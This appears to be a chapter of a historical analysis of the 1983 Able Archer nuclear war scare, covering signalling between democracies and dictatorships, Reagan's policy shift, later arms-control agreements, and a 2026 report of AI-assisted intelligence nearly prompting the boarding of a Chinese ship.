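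The argument for firmness is a strong case against giving up the missiles but a weaker defence of the secret probes along the Soviet border. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, because a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Firmness can persuade a rival that attacking would be disastrous, but he may still strike first if he believes that waiting would be disastrous too. The supporters of firmness assumed that Soviet leaders already knew they would be safe if they held back. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called that kind of assumption an "especially grave error".

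Some steps might have reassured Moscow without rewarding it. The Helsinki rules on notice and observers covered Reforger but not a headquarters exercise with few troops, even one that rehearsed nuclear war. NATO could have announced Able Archer's dates and purpose in advance without weakening its defences. But an attacker might have made the same announcement as a trick, so the notice alone would not have proved much. Inviting Soviet observers would have been more convincing, because an attacker would not want them in the building, but NATO could hardly have let them watch its secret procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

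Reagan thought he could reassure the Soviets and still be firm with them. By November 1983 he had been telling them for more than two years that the United States did not intend to attack. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that, "without being in any way soft on them", someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do it.

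## How much did the difference between the two regimes matter?

Reagan's diary entry about reassuring Moscow is surprising because the United States debated its weapons in public. American newspapers covered new missiles, Congress voted openly on funding them, and the Soviet embassy could follow both. If openness makes a government's intentions easy to judge, Soviet officials should have had little need to be told that Washington was not planning an attack.

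One explanation for the war scare is that a dictatorship and a democracy could not understand each other. The evidence that Washington could not see into the closed Soviet system is better than the evidence that Soviet fear came from misreading an open, democratic country.

### Why a democracy might be easier to believe

The case for democratic openness began as a theory about threats. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) described a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can, at every moment, attack, raise the stakes or give way. Leaders who give way are punished by people at home, and these "audience costs" grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. Voters can remove a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can, so Fearon expected democracies to make more believable threats.

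Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, used a simple model of such a crisis. One state demands something from another, which concedes or resists. If it resists, the challenger backs down or fights. Let *w* be what the challenger expects to gain from war after subtracting its costs, and *a* the audience cost of retreat. The challenger fights if

$$w>-a$$

With no audience cost, a leader fights only if he expects to gain. If the audience cost *a* is 0.3, a leader who expects to lose 0.2 by fighting will fight anyway, because retreating would lose him 0.3. Leaders who foresee this and don't want a war will avoid making the threat, so the threats that democracies do make are more often serious.

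Schultz argues that opposition parties make bluffing harder because they gain by exposing a government that lacks support for war. He also cites Eric Siegel's argument that a free press lets foreigners learn about a state's forces, preferences and internal disagreements.

He tested the theory on military disputes from 1816 to 1980 and found that states resisted threats from democracies less often than threats from other governments. The effect was about as large as that of turning the challenger from a minor power into a major one. This suggests that democracy mainly reveals what leaders intend. If it mainly restrained them, the targets of a democracy's threats should have doubted those threats and resisted more often.

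Other scholars have questioned the result or the theory behind it. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, point out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which are especially likely to lead to war, and can therefore choose their crises carefully. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that scholars underestimate how far autocratic leaders must also answer to people at home. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to answer to his colleagues, who removed him in 1964, but foreigners could not observe their deliberations.

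Even if Fearon and Schultz are right, audience costs would have done little to reassure Moscow in 1983, because they make threats to fight more credible. Voters can punish a president who threatens war and then retreats, but they can do very little about one who promises peace and then launches a surprise nuclear attack. The Pershing II deployment was a good example of democratic signalling. West Germans had argued about the missiles for years and marched against them, and their government's persistence showed Moscow that NATO was serious about the weapons Soviet leaders feared.

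An opposition and a free press could offer more reassurance, since somebody would almost certainly object if a government tried to lead an unwilling country into a long war. But a nuclear first strike would involve far fewer people and much less public preparation. The United States was also most secretive about the activities that made Soviet officers most nervous, such as the border probes that only a small circle in Washington knew about.

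### What a fearful reader could find

Two American political scientists, Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, doubted that more information calms a crisis. In a 1999 study of seven crises, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that openness often made matters worse. The crises ranged from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war.

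Their clearest example is the war between Israel and Egypt in June 1967. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press, which emphasised ministers' most belligerent statements but reported that the public was divided. There was so much material that he could "see whatever he wanted" in it, and he assumed that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. Nasser's mistake was overconfidence, but a frightened reader can also find support for his fears in such material.

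Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of public statements in a peaceful democracy sound like threats of war, and 10 per cent do in one planning an attack. A foreign officer reads 100 statements and finds five threats. If he counts all 100 statements and treats them as independent, the evidence favours peace by about five to one. If he looks for a single threat and reports it, he has learned almost nothing, because 100 statements from either country would nearly always include one. A free press therefore helps a careful reader, but it also gives an alarmist more threats to quote.

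Because Finel and Lord studied crises, they could not count the quarrels that openness had kept from becoming crises. Lord thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance, but "unlikely to be an easy route to peace".

Soviet observers in 1983 could find both hostile and reassuring signals from the United States. In June 1982 Reagan had told the British Parliament that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism "on the ash-heap of history". His "Evil Empire" speech in March 1983 also called for cuts in nuclear arsenals and, one day, their total elimination, but Miles notes that his remarks about the Soviet Union overshadowed this. In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy a town in Kansas. A patient analyst could have concluded from the film and the nuclear freeze movement that Americans dreaded a nuclear war.

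Soviet officials had an ideological reason to discount such evidence. Marxism-Leninism taught that the owners of capital held the real power in Western countries, whatever voters and newspapers wanted. This may be why the KGB told its officers to watch bankers. Miles found that even in 1985, Soviet experts on the United States believed that a second Carter administration would have followed the same policy towards Moscow as Reagan's. Anyone who thought elections changed nothing would have had little reason to treat the public debate around them as evidence of what the government would do.

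But the ideology also produced interpretations that did not imply an attack was coming. The East German defence minister told his party leader that the autumn exercises were a way for Washington to tighten its control over its allies. KGB officials saw Able Archer 83 partly as a display of Western unity. In 1981 East German analysts had even hoped that military spending would leave so little for social programmes that Western voters would turn to socialist parties.

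### What Soviet secrecy hid

Americans who tried to understand Moscow had the opposite difficulty. The Soviet government presented a single position in public, and it had warned of Western aggression for so long that American officials could learn little from a new warning and could easily dismiss it as propaganda.

The Soviet government also hid the evidence that might have made its warnings believable. It kept the air force's alert secret, and doubts about RYaN appeared only in confidential papers. Andropov had not been seen in public since 18 August and missed the celebrations on 7 November, so outsiders could only guess who was making decisions. If Soviet journalists had been free to report on the grounded squadrons in East Germany, or to argue about whether the Americans really planned to attack, Western analysts would have had more evidence than official slogans.

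Each side learned some of its most useful facts from spying. Moscow had Rainer Rupp's reports from inside NATO headquarters and its own monitoring of NATO's nuclear release network. The West relied on Oleg Gordievsky and on intercepted messages. Rupp was in some ways a better source of reassurance than a presidential speech, because NATO did not know he was there and could not have staged what he saw. If his reports calmed anyone in Moscow, they did so by revealing what NATO was trying to hide. They could not have reassured a leader who distrusted secret agents as Stalin did, and no document shows that they reached Andropov.

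Secrecy helped in another way in 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over the Upper Nile. Both countries had free newspapers, which played up belligerent remarks and neglected conciliatory ones. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the main policymakers shielded themselves from this pressure and kept exchanging secret messages. They avoided war, but only because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

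### Causes that could operate between any two states

The regimes hardly changed between 1972 and 1983, so the difference between them cannot by itself explain why alarm rose. The same dictatorship and the same democracy had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to give notice of large manoeuvres. Lewis points out that leaders in both capitals sensed the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but had "no such shared reality" in 1983. States with similar systems have also come close to war, as Britain and France, both open, did in 1898 and China and the Soviet Union, both closed, did in 1969.

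The table compares the difference between the regimes with four other causes.

| Cause | What one would expect if it mattered most | Evidence from 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Different regimes | Lasting mistrust, with each side misreading the other in its own way | Washington missed Soviet fear, but mistrust had risen and fallen under the same regimes |
| First-strike weapons | Fear that follows new weapons and centres on missile silos and command posts | A close match in Warsaw Pact papers, though the air alert came before the first Pershing IIs |
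| Memory of 1941 | More alarm among older officials, and a dread of reacting too late | Some evidence of both, but the memory was just as strong in the calmer 1970s |
| Bureaucratic incentives | Alarming reports from officers who do not believe them | Strong evidence from the KGB's London station, but little that would explain the air force's alert |
| A dying leader | Slow decisions, and alarm that grows as he weakens | Andropov was absent, but he had talked of nuclear war since at least 1980 and the Politburo could meet without him |

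New weapons best explain the timing of the general alarm. Miles finds that Warsaw Pact analysts worried that the MX, the Trident D-5 and new cruise missiles would eventually give the West a dominant position. A Soviet briefing paper of June 1983 described Western Europe as a "launching pad for U.S. first-strike nuclear missiles", but officials had prepared it for a meeting with Chancellor Kohl, whom they wanted to influence, so the analysts' internal papers are more convincing. Two democracies with such missiles in range of each other's capitals would have had just as little warning time, though perhaps less reason to imagine an attack.

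The memory of 1941 made the short warning time more frightening. Stalin had failed to act on the warnings he received, and General Viktor Esin, a veteran of the missile forces, remembered a similar worry in the 1980s. Soviet missile defence officers thought the greatest danger was that a warning would reach the leaders too slowly and that the leaders would then take too long to decide.

The incentive to send alarming reports is harder to separate from the type of regime. KGB officers who doubted their orders could not go to a newspaper or a parliamentary committee. Still, any intelligence service may punish a missed attack more severely than a false alarm, and American procedure also kept a dissenting view out of the August 1984 estimate. Andropov's illness did less to cause fear than to hinder reassurance, because the man Washington most needed to convince was in the hospital.

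Moscow's fear came more from weapons and memory than from the difference between the two regimes. That difference mattered more to Washington's failure to recognise the fear, because Soviet secrecy and propaganda made it harder to see.

### General Milley's calls to Beijing

The United States faced a similar problem with China in October 2020. According to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*, senior Pentagon officials saw intelligence that the Chinese were worried about a surprise American attack. One source blamed bad Chinese intelligence and "wag the dog" thinking, the idea that a leader might start a war to win votes. Some Chinese observers saw the presidential election on 3 November as a motive for war, although theorists of democracy see elections as a check on leaders who want one.

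The suspicion had been growing since the summer. After incidents in the South China Sea, the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, called his American counterpart, Mark Esper, in August to say that both sides should try to avoid conflict. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that Beijing then ordered its troops there not to fire first. Chinese state media speculated about an "October surprise", a crisis that President Donald Trump might create before the vote.

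Esper had his staff tell Beijing privately that the United States did not intend to attack. He also learned that planners had moved a deployment to Asia forward by a couple of weeks to allow for Covid quarantine, and postponed the exercise until after the election. The postponement was a modest but sensible step, because it removed a possible cover for an attack and Chinese officers could observe the result. On 29 October a Chinese military spokesman publicly acknowledged Esper's assurance.

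The next day General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They had already spoken in December 2019 and April 2020, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021). In *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021), Milley told the Senate on 28 September 2021 that he had acted at Esper's direction, with eight people on the call. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China and that it was his job to convey this. His message was "We are not going to attack you." He called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. The Chinese had requested that call on 31 December.

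In his written statement, Milley said intelligence had led American officials to believe the Chinese feared an "imminent" attack. He left that word out when he spoke to the senators, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). The omission may mean nothing, but historians of 1983 disagree about the same distinction between fearing an attack and expecting one soon. The Washington Times (2021) quotes him as telling the committee that the Chinese were also "misinterpreting what was happening inside our own country politically", the danger Finel and Lord described.

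The call caused a scandal when the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in their book *Peril* that Milley had promised Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." In a letter to President Biden, Rubio (2021), a Republican senator, accused the general of contemplating a "treasonous leak" and demanded his dismissal. Rubio argued that Milley had undermined civilian control of the armed forces and the president's bargaining power. Milley told a House committee that critics had misunderstood the context and that he "would never tip off any enemy", according to the Washington Examiner's *Milley under fire* (2021). One of Axios's sources remembered a milder point, that both men would know if war was coming, so China had no reason to strike first.

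If Milley did make the promise, it went further than any American assurance of 1983, because it gave up the advantage of surprise, which an aggressor would want to keep. But Li could rely on it only if he believed Milley would disobey a president who ordered a surprise attack, and Milley told Congress that he would not.

Other critics doubted that China had been afraid. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said there had been "nothing to de-escalate", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, were also unaware of any intelligence that China feared an attack. A former State Department official told The Washington Times that Beijing had long used talk of an American attack to influence decision-makers such as Milley. American analysts had made a similar argument about Moscow in 1984. The objection has some force, because Milley's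 published timeline relied partly on Chinese state media and scholars.

The Pentagon's annual report on China supported Milley's account, according to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War Ahead of 2020 Election*, but the report came from his own department. The underlying intelligence is still secret. In May 2025, two Republican senators were still pressing the Pentagon's inspector general about Milley's conduct, according to The Federalist's *Banks, Grassley Press Pentagon IG for Answers on Mark Milley's Alleged Misconduct* (2025).

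Even on the critics' account, American officials delivered a clear assurance to a closed rival. According to *Peril*, Li replied that he took Milley at his word. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether the assurance changed any minds above him. The channels also remained fragile. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) notes that the two armed forces held their first working group on crisis communications that October, but that the Chinese declined talks on maritime safety in December. American openness also had a drawback, because the furore over Milley's call gave later generals a reason to hesitate before making a similar one.

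### Fear in Washington in 2022

Democratic governments can also fear that a rival will use nuclear weapons, as Washington did in the autumn of 2022 during the war in Ukraine. The United States had a free press, an elected president and no Marxist theory of its rival, but this did not prevent the fear. American officials also had better grounds for it than Soviet leaders had in 1983, because Russia was already fighting a major war and had made nuclear threats.

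The type of regime made a large difference to how quickly each side could learn of the other's fear. In early October 2022 President Biden spoke at a party fundraiser of the risk of "Armageddon", and newspapers reported it the next day, so Moscow could learn of the American fear almost at once. Americans had needed years of intercepts, defectors and secret reports to piece together the Soviet alarm of 1983.

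Russian secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about Moscow's intentions. Lewis reports that some American officials believed deterrence had worked, but it could have worked only if Moscow had been planning a strike. Most American analysts underestimated the Soviet government's fear in 1983, and their successors may have overestimated the danger in 2022. The Russian files that could show whether they did are closed.

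## What changed after 1983, and did the scare cause it?

Two months after Able Archer 83, Reagan gave a televised speech offering the Soviet Union a serious dialogue. In September 1984 he received Andrei Gromyko at the White House, his first meeting as president with a member of the Politburo. In November 1985 he met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva, where they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

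Much of the new policy was older than Able Archer, and American intelligence pieced together most of the Soviet alert only after Reagan had ordered a review of his approach to Moscow. Some scholars nonetheless explain this change largely by the war scare.

### What Reagan saw and heard that autumn

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, four weeks before Able Archer began and six weeks before ABC broadcast the film. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". By 18 November he was more combative, calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planning to "take it over" by saying it showed why his policy had to continue.

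That same day Reagan attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he found "most sobering". He had already received a full briefing on the war plans on 26 February 1982, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. In the outline for that briefing, the possible death toll from a massive Soviet attack was 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. In The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, the journalist Marc Ambinder mistakenly describes a briefing from around November 1983 as Reagan's first on the plans. The November briefing, which may well have shaken Reagan, covered a plan that the Joint Chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request.

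In that day's diary entry, Reagan wrote of reassuring the "paranoid" Soviets but also asked what they had "that anyone would want". He evidently found their fear absurd but still thought it worth answering. The entry doesn't mention Able Archer, and it is hard to establish what he knew about the Soviet reaction by then. A classified bulletin for senior officials had carried an item about the reaction on 10 November. But Jones and colleagues report that during the exercise, the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary written for Reagan himself, mentioned neither the exercise nor the Soviet response. McFarlane recalled in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times during their trip to Asia that week, which is hard to reconcile with his more dismissive account of 1988.

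On 16 November Reagan told McFarlane and Shultz to form a small secret group to review policy towards Moscow. It met over breakfast three days later. *Saturday Group Notes* (1983), the minutes held in the Reagan Library, records the members' reasons for a new approach. McFarlane said that three years of rebuilding had put the United States in "a position of strength". Vice President Bush wanted to correct the public's uneasy impression that the two governments were not talking. Robert Gates of the CIA thought the prospects for the next year "dismal" and suggested laying foundations for Reagan's second term. The released minutes do not mention Able Archer, and only Lawrence Eagleburger came close to discussing the danger of that month. He warned that the Soviets could be dangerous when they were in trouble and unsure of their leadership, and he wanted steps to reduce "the potential for miscalculation".

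### The speech of 16 January 1984

The group wanted a clear public statement of policy. Jack Matlock, the White House Soviet specialist, began drafting a speech in November and finished in mid-December. He wanted Reagan to give it before Christmas, to separate it from the election year, but the White House postponed it until January.

Reagan told viewers that deterrence was "not the beginning and end of our policy toward the Soviet Union", and he ended by imagining an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American one. He also claimed, in the text published by American Rhetoric (1984), that "we are safer now" because the United States had restored its deterrent. Matlock had made the same argument in a private memorandum to McFarlane, writing that a direct military confrontation between the superpowers had become less likely. The memorandum is better evidence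 of private belief than the speech, since a president might say this in public whatever he feared. Neither man wrote as if he thought the superpowers had just come close to war.

The speech was partly meant for Western listeners. In *Soviet Speech* (Fortier, 1984), a memorandum written nine days beforehand, a National Security Council staff member called for "a message of reassurance" to a broader Western audience, in part to renew support for the continuing competition with Moscow. Reagan similarly wrote in his diary that he wanted to counter Soviet propaganda that he was not sincere about peace.

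The speech was better received in Europe than in Moscow. According to Matlock's later account, quoted in Foreign Relations of the United States, aides to the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said that Genscher danced for joy as he read it. Moscow did receive the message, since the White House had alerted Ambassador Dobrynin and sent the Soviet foreign ministry an advance text. The Soviet news agency TASS still dismissed it as propaganda. The speech alone could not show that Reagan was sincere, because a hostile president seeking re-election could have given it too.

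### Advice about the next exercise

Two documents suggest that some officials had become warier of nuclear exercises. Both concern Night Train 84, a worldwide command-post exercise planned for April 1984. Its script began with a Soviet invasion of Central Europe and ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

The better-known warning, that the exercise might seem to show an intent to use nuclear weapons, comes from a Joint Chiefs' brief in the Reagan Library's *Matlock CHRON December 1983* (1983). It is usually attributed to Colin Powell, but he forwarded the brief and wrote only the short cover note, dated 8 December 1983. The brief adds that the exercise might also show strength of purpose, and considers the possible effect on arms talks and summit preparations. It does not discuss whether the Soviets might strike first.

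Matlock and a colleague, Tyrus Cobb, objected to the exercise four days later. They expected the script to leak, and feared that it would damage Reagan's image as a peacemaker and frighten Europeans at a delicate moment for the new missiles. They asked whether the story could end in a peaceful settlement after an alert. Matlock was the president's own Soviet specialist, and he was writing only a month after Able Archer. Yet the memorandum does not mention the risk of frightening Moscow, which the war scare is supposed to have taught the White House to see.

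Herbert Meyer raised the Soviet reaction to Able Archer in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council (Meyer)*, which he sent to the heads of the CIA on 29 March 1984. He noted that the coming exercises would include the live firing of a Poseidon missile from a submarine. If Able Archer had scared the Soviets, he wrote, these exercises "could really frighten them". He asked whether to tell the secretary of defense that Soviet concern might be greater than most officials believed.

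The National Security Archive cites this memorandum as a sign that some officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future exercises. In the released text, Meyer asked only about warning officials in Washington, but censors have removed most of the document. Night Train went ahead from 5 to 13 April, and no published record shows whether anyone changed it because of Meyer's advice.

### Testing the explanations by date

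The political scientist Beth Fischer has made the best-known case for the scare's influence. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), she argued that Reagan changed course with his January 1984 speech, fourteen months before Gorbachev took power, and that Able Archer and *The Day After* were among the causes. Jonathan DiCicco argued in 2011 that the exercise had undermined Reagan's assumption that Soviet leaders knew America to be peaceful, and that seeing they might be afraid allowed him to take a first step towards them. Both scholars are right that Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain the January speech.

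Shultz's earlier plans can explain much of the change. On 19 January 1983 he proposed a more intense dialogue with Moscow and a possible summit. William Clark, then the national security adviser, turned him down. Clark (1983), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*, called the idea "somewhat premature" and warned that talks at many levels let Moscow exploit disagreements among Americans. Shultz persisted. According to the November minutes, he had intended his September 1983 meeting with Gromyko in Madrid to be the first of a series, in which Gromyko might see Reagan in Washington and Shultz might go to Moscow. That plan ended when the Soviets shot down flight 007. Reagan's meeting with Gromyko in September 1984 was therefore much like one Shultz had hoped for a year earlier.

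Even the wording of American policy stayed the same. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* (Shultz, 1983), written in March, described the policy as "realism, strength, and dialogue", and Matlock listed the same three "pillars" for the January 1984 speech. The four subjects Shultz wanted to discuss with Moscow were arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, traces them to a directive that Reagan signed on 17 January 1983.

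One element of the new approach answered a Soviet complaint that predated Able Archer. Matlock (1983), in *Hartman-Gromyko Meeting*, reported on 28 October that Gromyko had accused the administration of denying the Soviet leaders' legitimacy and trying to bring down their system. Matlock thought the complaint largely self-serving. Three weeks later, however, the small group had a paper advising the United States not to openly challenge the legitimacy of the Soviet system.

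| Proposed cause | Key dates | How well the timing fits |
|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Reagan sees it on 10 October 1983 | Well for his mood, but in November he wanted to use it to defend his existing policy |
| News of the Soviet alert | First report by 10 November 1983; much more from December to June 1984 | Weakly for the January speech, better for his interest in a summit |
| Shultz's plans and influence | January to September 1983; Clark leaves the White House in October | Well, and the speech reused Shultz's framework |
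| Growing American strength | The small group cites it on 19 November; the first Pershing IIs arrive on 23 November | Well |
| The presidential election | 6 November 1984 | Well for the speech and the Gromyko meeting, but Geneva came a year after the vote |
| Gorbachev | Takes power in March 1985 | Too late for the speech, but in time for all the later agreements |

The phrase about a nuclear war that "cannot be won" is older still. Reagan had used it in a radio address in April 1982, and he said almost the same thing to the Japanese parliament on the day Able Archer ended. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz recalled that Reagan had used it before Geneva, and that Weinberger had tried to sabotage the summit. In 1985, for the first time, a Soviet leader signed the sentence too.

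The evidence that the scare affected Reagan is better for the middle of 1984. On 14 June he wrote in his diary that the Soviets might be plotting against America, but that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to explore this face to face with Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor. By then the British had passed on their warning and the intelligence agencies had written their first estimate. This is close to what DiCicco describes, though the diary entry mentions a letter from Chernenko and not the exercise. In his 1990 memoirs Reagan wrote that many Soviet officials had feared Americans as "potential aggressors", which he said he had learned by dealing with Soviet leaders and with other heads of state who knew them.

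American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination The reagan reversal* argues that Reagan was more complex than Beth Fischer allows, and had shown some flexibility when his advisers gave him conflicting advice. This fits the documents. Shultz's agenda, American confidence and the election are enough to explain Reagan's conciliatory speech in January 1984, but not why he began to wonder whether the Soviets were afraid of him. The scare probably contributed to that. It also seems to have strengthened his wish to meet a Soviet leader, without creating the conciliatory policy.

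### How the later agreements worked

The agreements of 1986 to 1989 dealt with several of the weaknesses both governments had shown in 1983, but the ideas behind them mostly predated Able Archer. European governments had agreed in September 1983 to hold the conference that produced the Stockholm rules. Reagan had proposed advance notice of missile tests and major exercises in November 1982. That same year, several senators, including Sam Nunn, had persuaded Congress to order a study of how the two powers could communicate better in a crisis.

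| Agreement | Main duty | Weakness it addressed | Would it have covered Able Archer 83? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; observers from 17,000 troops | An army could hide an invasion inside a manoeuvre | No, too few troops |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, 1987 | A permanent link for official notices | No routine channel for technical messages | Only if Washington chose to send a message |
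| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Very short warning times | No, but it removed the Pershing IIs |
| Missile launch agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea | A test could look like an attack | No, nobody launched a missile |
| Strategic exercises agreement, 1989 | 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | A bomber exercise could look like preparation for war | No, the bombers flew only on paper |

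The thirty-five states at Stockholm tightened the Helsinki rules, which had asked for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and let the host decide whether to invite observers. Each government now had to publish a yearly calendar of its exercises and invite observers to the large ones. If another state suspected a breach, it could demand an inspection, and the host had to admit its inspectors within 36 hours. American officers first used this right near Minsk in August 1987. An attacker could still break the rules, but a large manoeuvre missing from the calendar would have been a warning.

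The Stockholm rules would have covered Reforger, in which 16,000 soldiers arrived by air, but not the Soviet alert of November 1983. The rules applied to aircraft only when they took part in a large land exercise, so Moscow could have armed its squadrons in East Germany without telling anyone.

The risk reduction centres opened in Washington and Moscow in April 1988. Officers staff them around the clock and exchange written messages in fixed formats, separately from the hotline between the two leaders. Either government may also send a voluntary message as a gesture of goodwill. Only this provision would have given Washington an easy way to tell Moscow when Able Archer would begin and end. Without it, giving notice of a routine exercise would have needed a diplomatic decision, and that might have made the notice look alarming.

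Under the INF Treaty the two powers destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. They first exchanged lists of their missiles and bases. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles being cut up, burned or blown up, and could return at short notice for thirteen years. Americans also continuously monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could therefore confirm that the other had given up weapons it would have wanted for a surprise attack.

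The two notice agreements would have helped more with Night Train than with Able Archer. The 1988 agreement would have required Washington to announce the Poseidon launch that worried Meyer. Under the 1989 agreement, Washington might have announced Global Shield, the bomber exercise that accompanied Night Train. Neither agreement would have helped Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, because his computer reported launches that never took place.

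Negotiators had good reason to count soldiers, missiles and bombers, because a rival can observe them. NATO could not open its secret nuclear release procedures to inspection in the same way, so the agreements did not cover rehearsals of those procedures, which had caused the trouble in November 1983.

### Gorbachev's cuts, and what remains

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, disband them, and cut Soviet forces in those countries by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. He also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units stationed there.

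The type of equipment the Soviets withdrew mattered more than the total size of the cuts. NATO had feared a sudden armoured attack across Germany for decades, and an army planning one would want to keep its forward tanks and river-crossing equipment. For this reason, Andrew Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions of these years as costly signals. The speech announcing the cuts proved little by itself, but Western observers could watch the tanks leave, starting in Hungary in April 1989.

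Gorbachev may have cut the Soviet army because the country could no longer afford it, which would make the cuts weaker evidence of peaceful intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Western official gives a 30 per cent chance that Moscow's intentions are peaceful, and thinks a peaceful government would make such cuts half the time. If a hostile government would make them only 5 per cent of the time, the cuts raise his estimate to 81 per cent. If economic trouble would drive even a hostile government to make them 25 per cent of the time, his estimate rises only to 46 per cent. But whatever Gorbachev's motives were, the cuts also made a surprise attack harder, which gave NATO some security that did not depend on trusting him.

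Three of the five agreements appear to remain in force in late 2026. The risk reduction centres and the two notice agreements have no expiry date, and neither government is known to have withdrawn from them. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two powers' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it used the centres to warn Washington roughly half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, which makes the older agreements more important.

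The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The Stockholm rules survive in an expanded form as the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, but Russia has largely stopped applying it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In recent years NATO has publicly announced its annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, before it begins, though none of these agreements requires it to.

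## Could AI-assisted intelligence repeat the misreadings of 1983?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

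### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters for American special forces. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined openly available information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military, and commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Officials examined the underlying intelligence only shortly before the operation, which they called off after discovering the chatbot's error.

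The whole account rests on four people whom CNN did not name. All four described the plan to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints passages in which two of them said that armed troops were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the command and the Pentagon declined to comment, but Schuler writes that they did not respond.

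The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. Without those details, it is hard to judge how bad the error was. A human expert might also have misjudged industrial equipment that has both civilian and nuclear uses, but a chatbot mistaking furniture for centrifuges would be a more serious failure.

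The claim about a near-war is the weakest part of the story. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before they had AI chatbots. Still, an armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port.

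### The same stages in 1983 and 2026

RYaN, the KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack, went through similar stages.

| Stage | RYaN in 1983 | The Chinese ship in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Ambiguous signs and rumours from officers abroad | Intelligence on the manifest, open sources and secret intercepts |
| Inference | Headquarters assumed that an attack was possible and looked for signs of it | A chatbot misidentified the cargo |
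| Presentation | Alarming reports that left out the officers' own doubts | A standard intelligence report written with AI |
| Human check | Sceptical officers mostly kept quiet | Officials went back to the evidence at the last moment |

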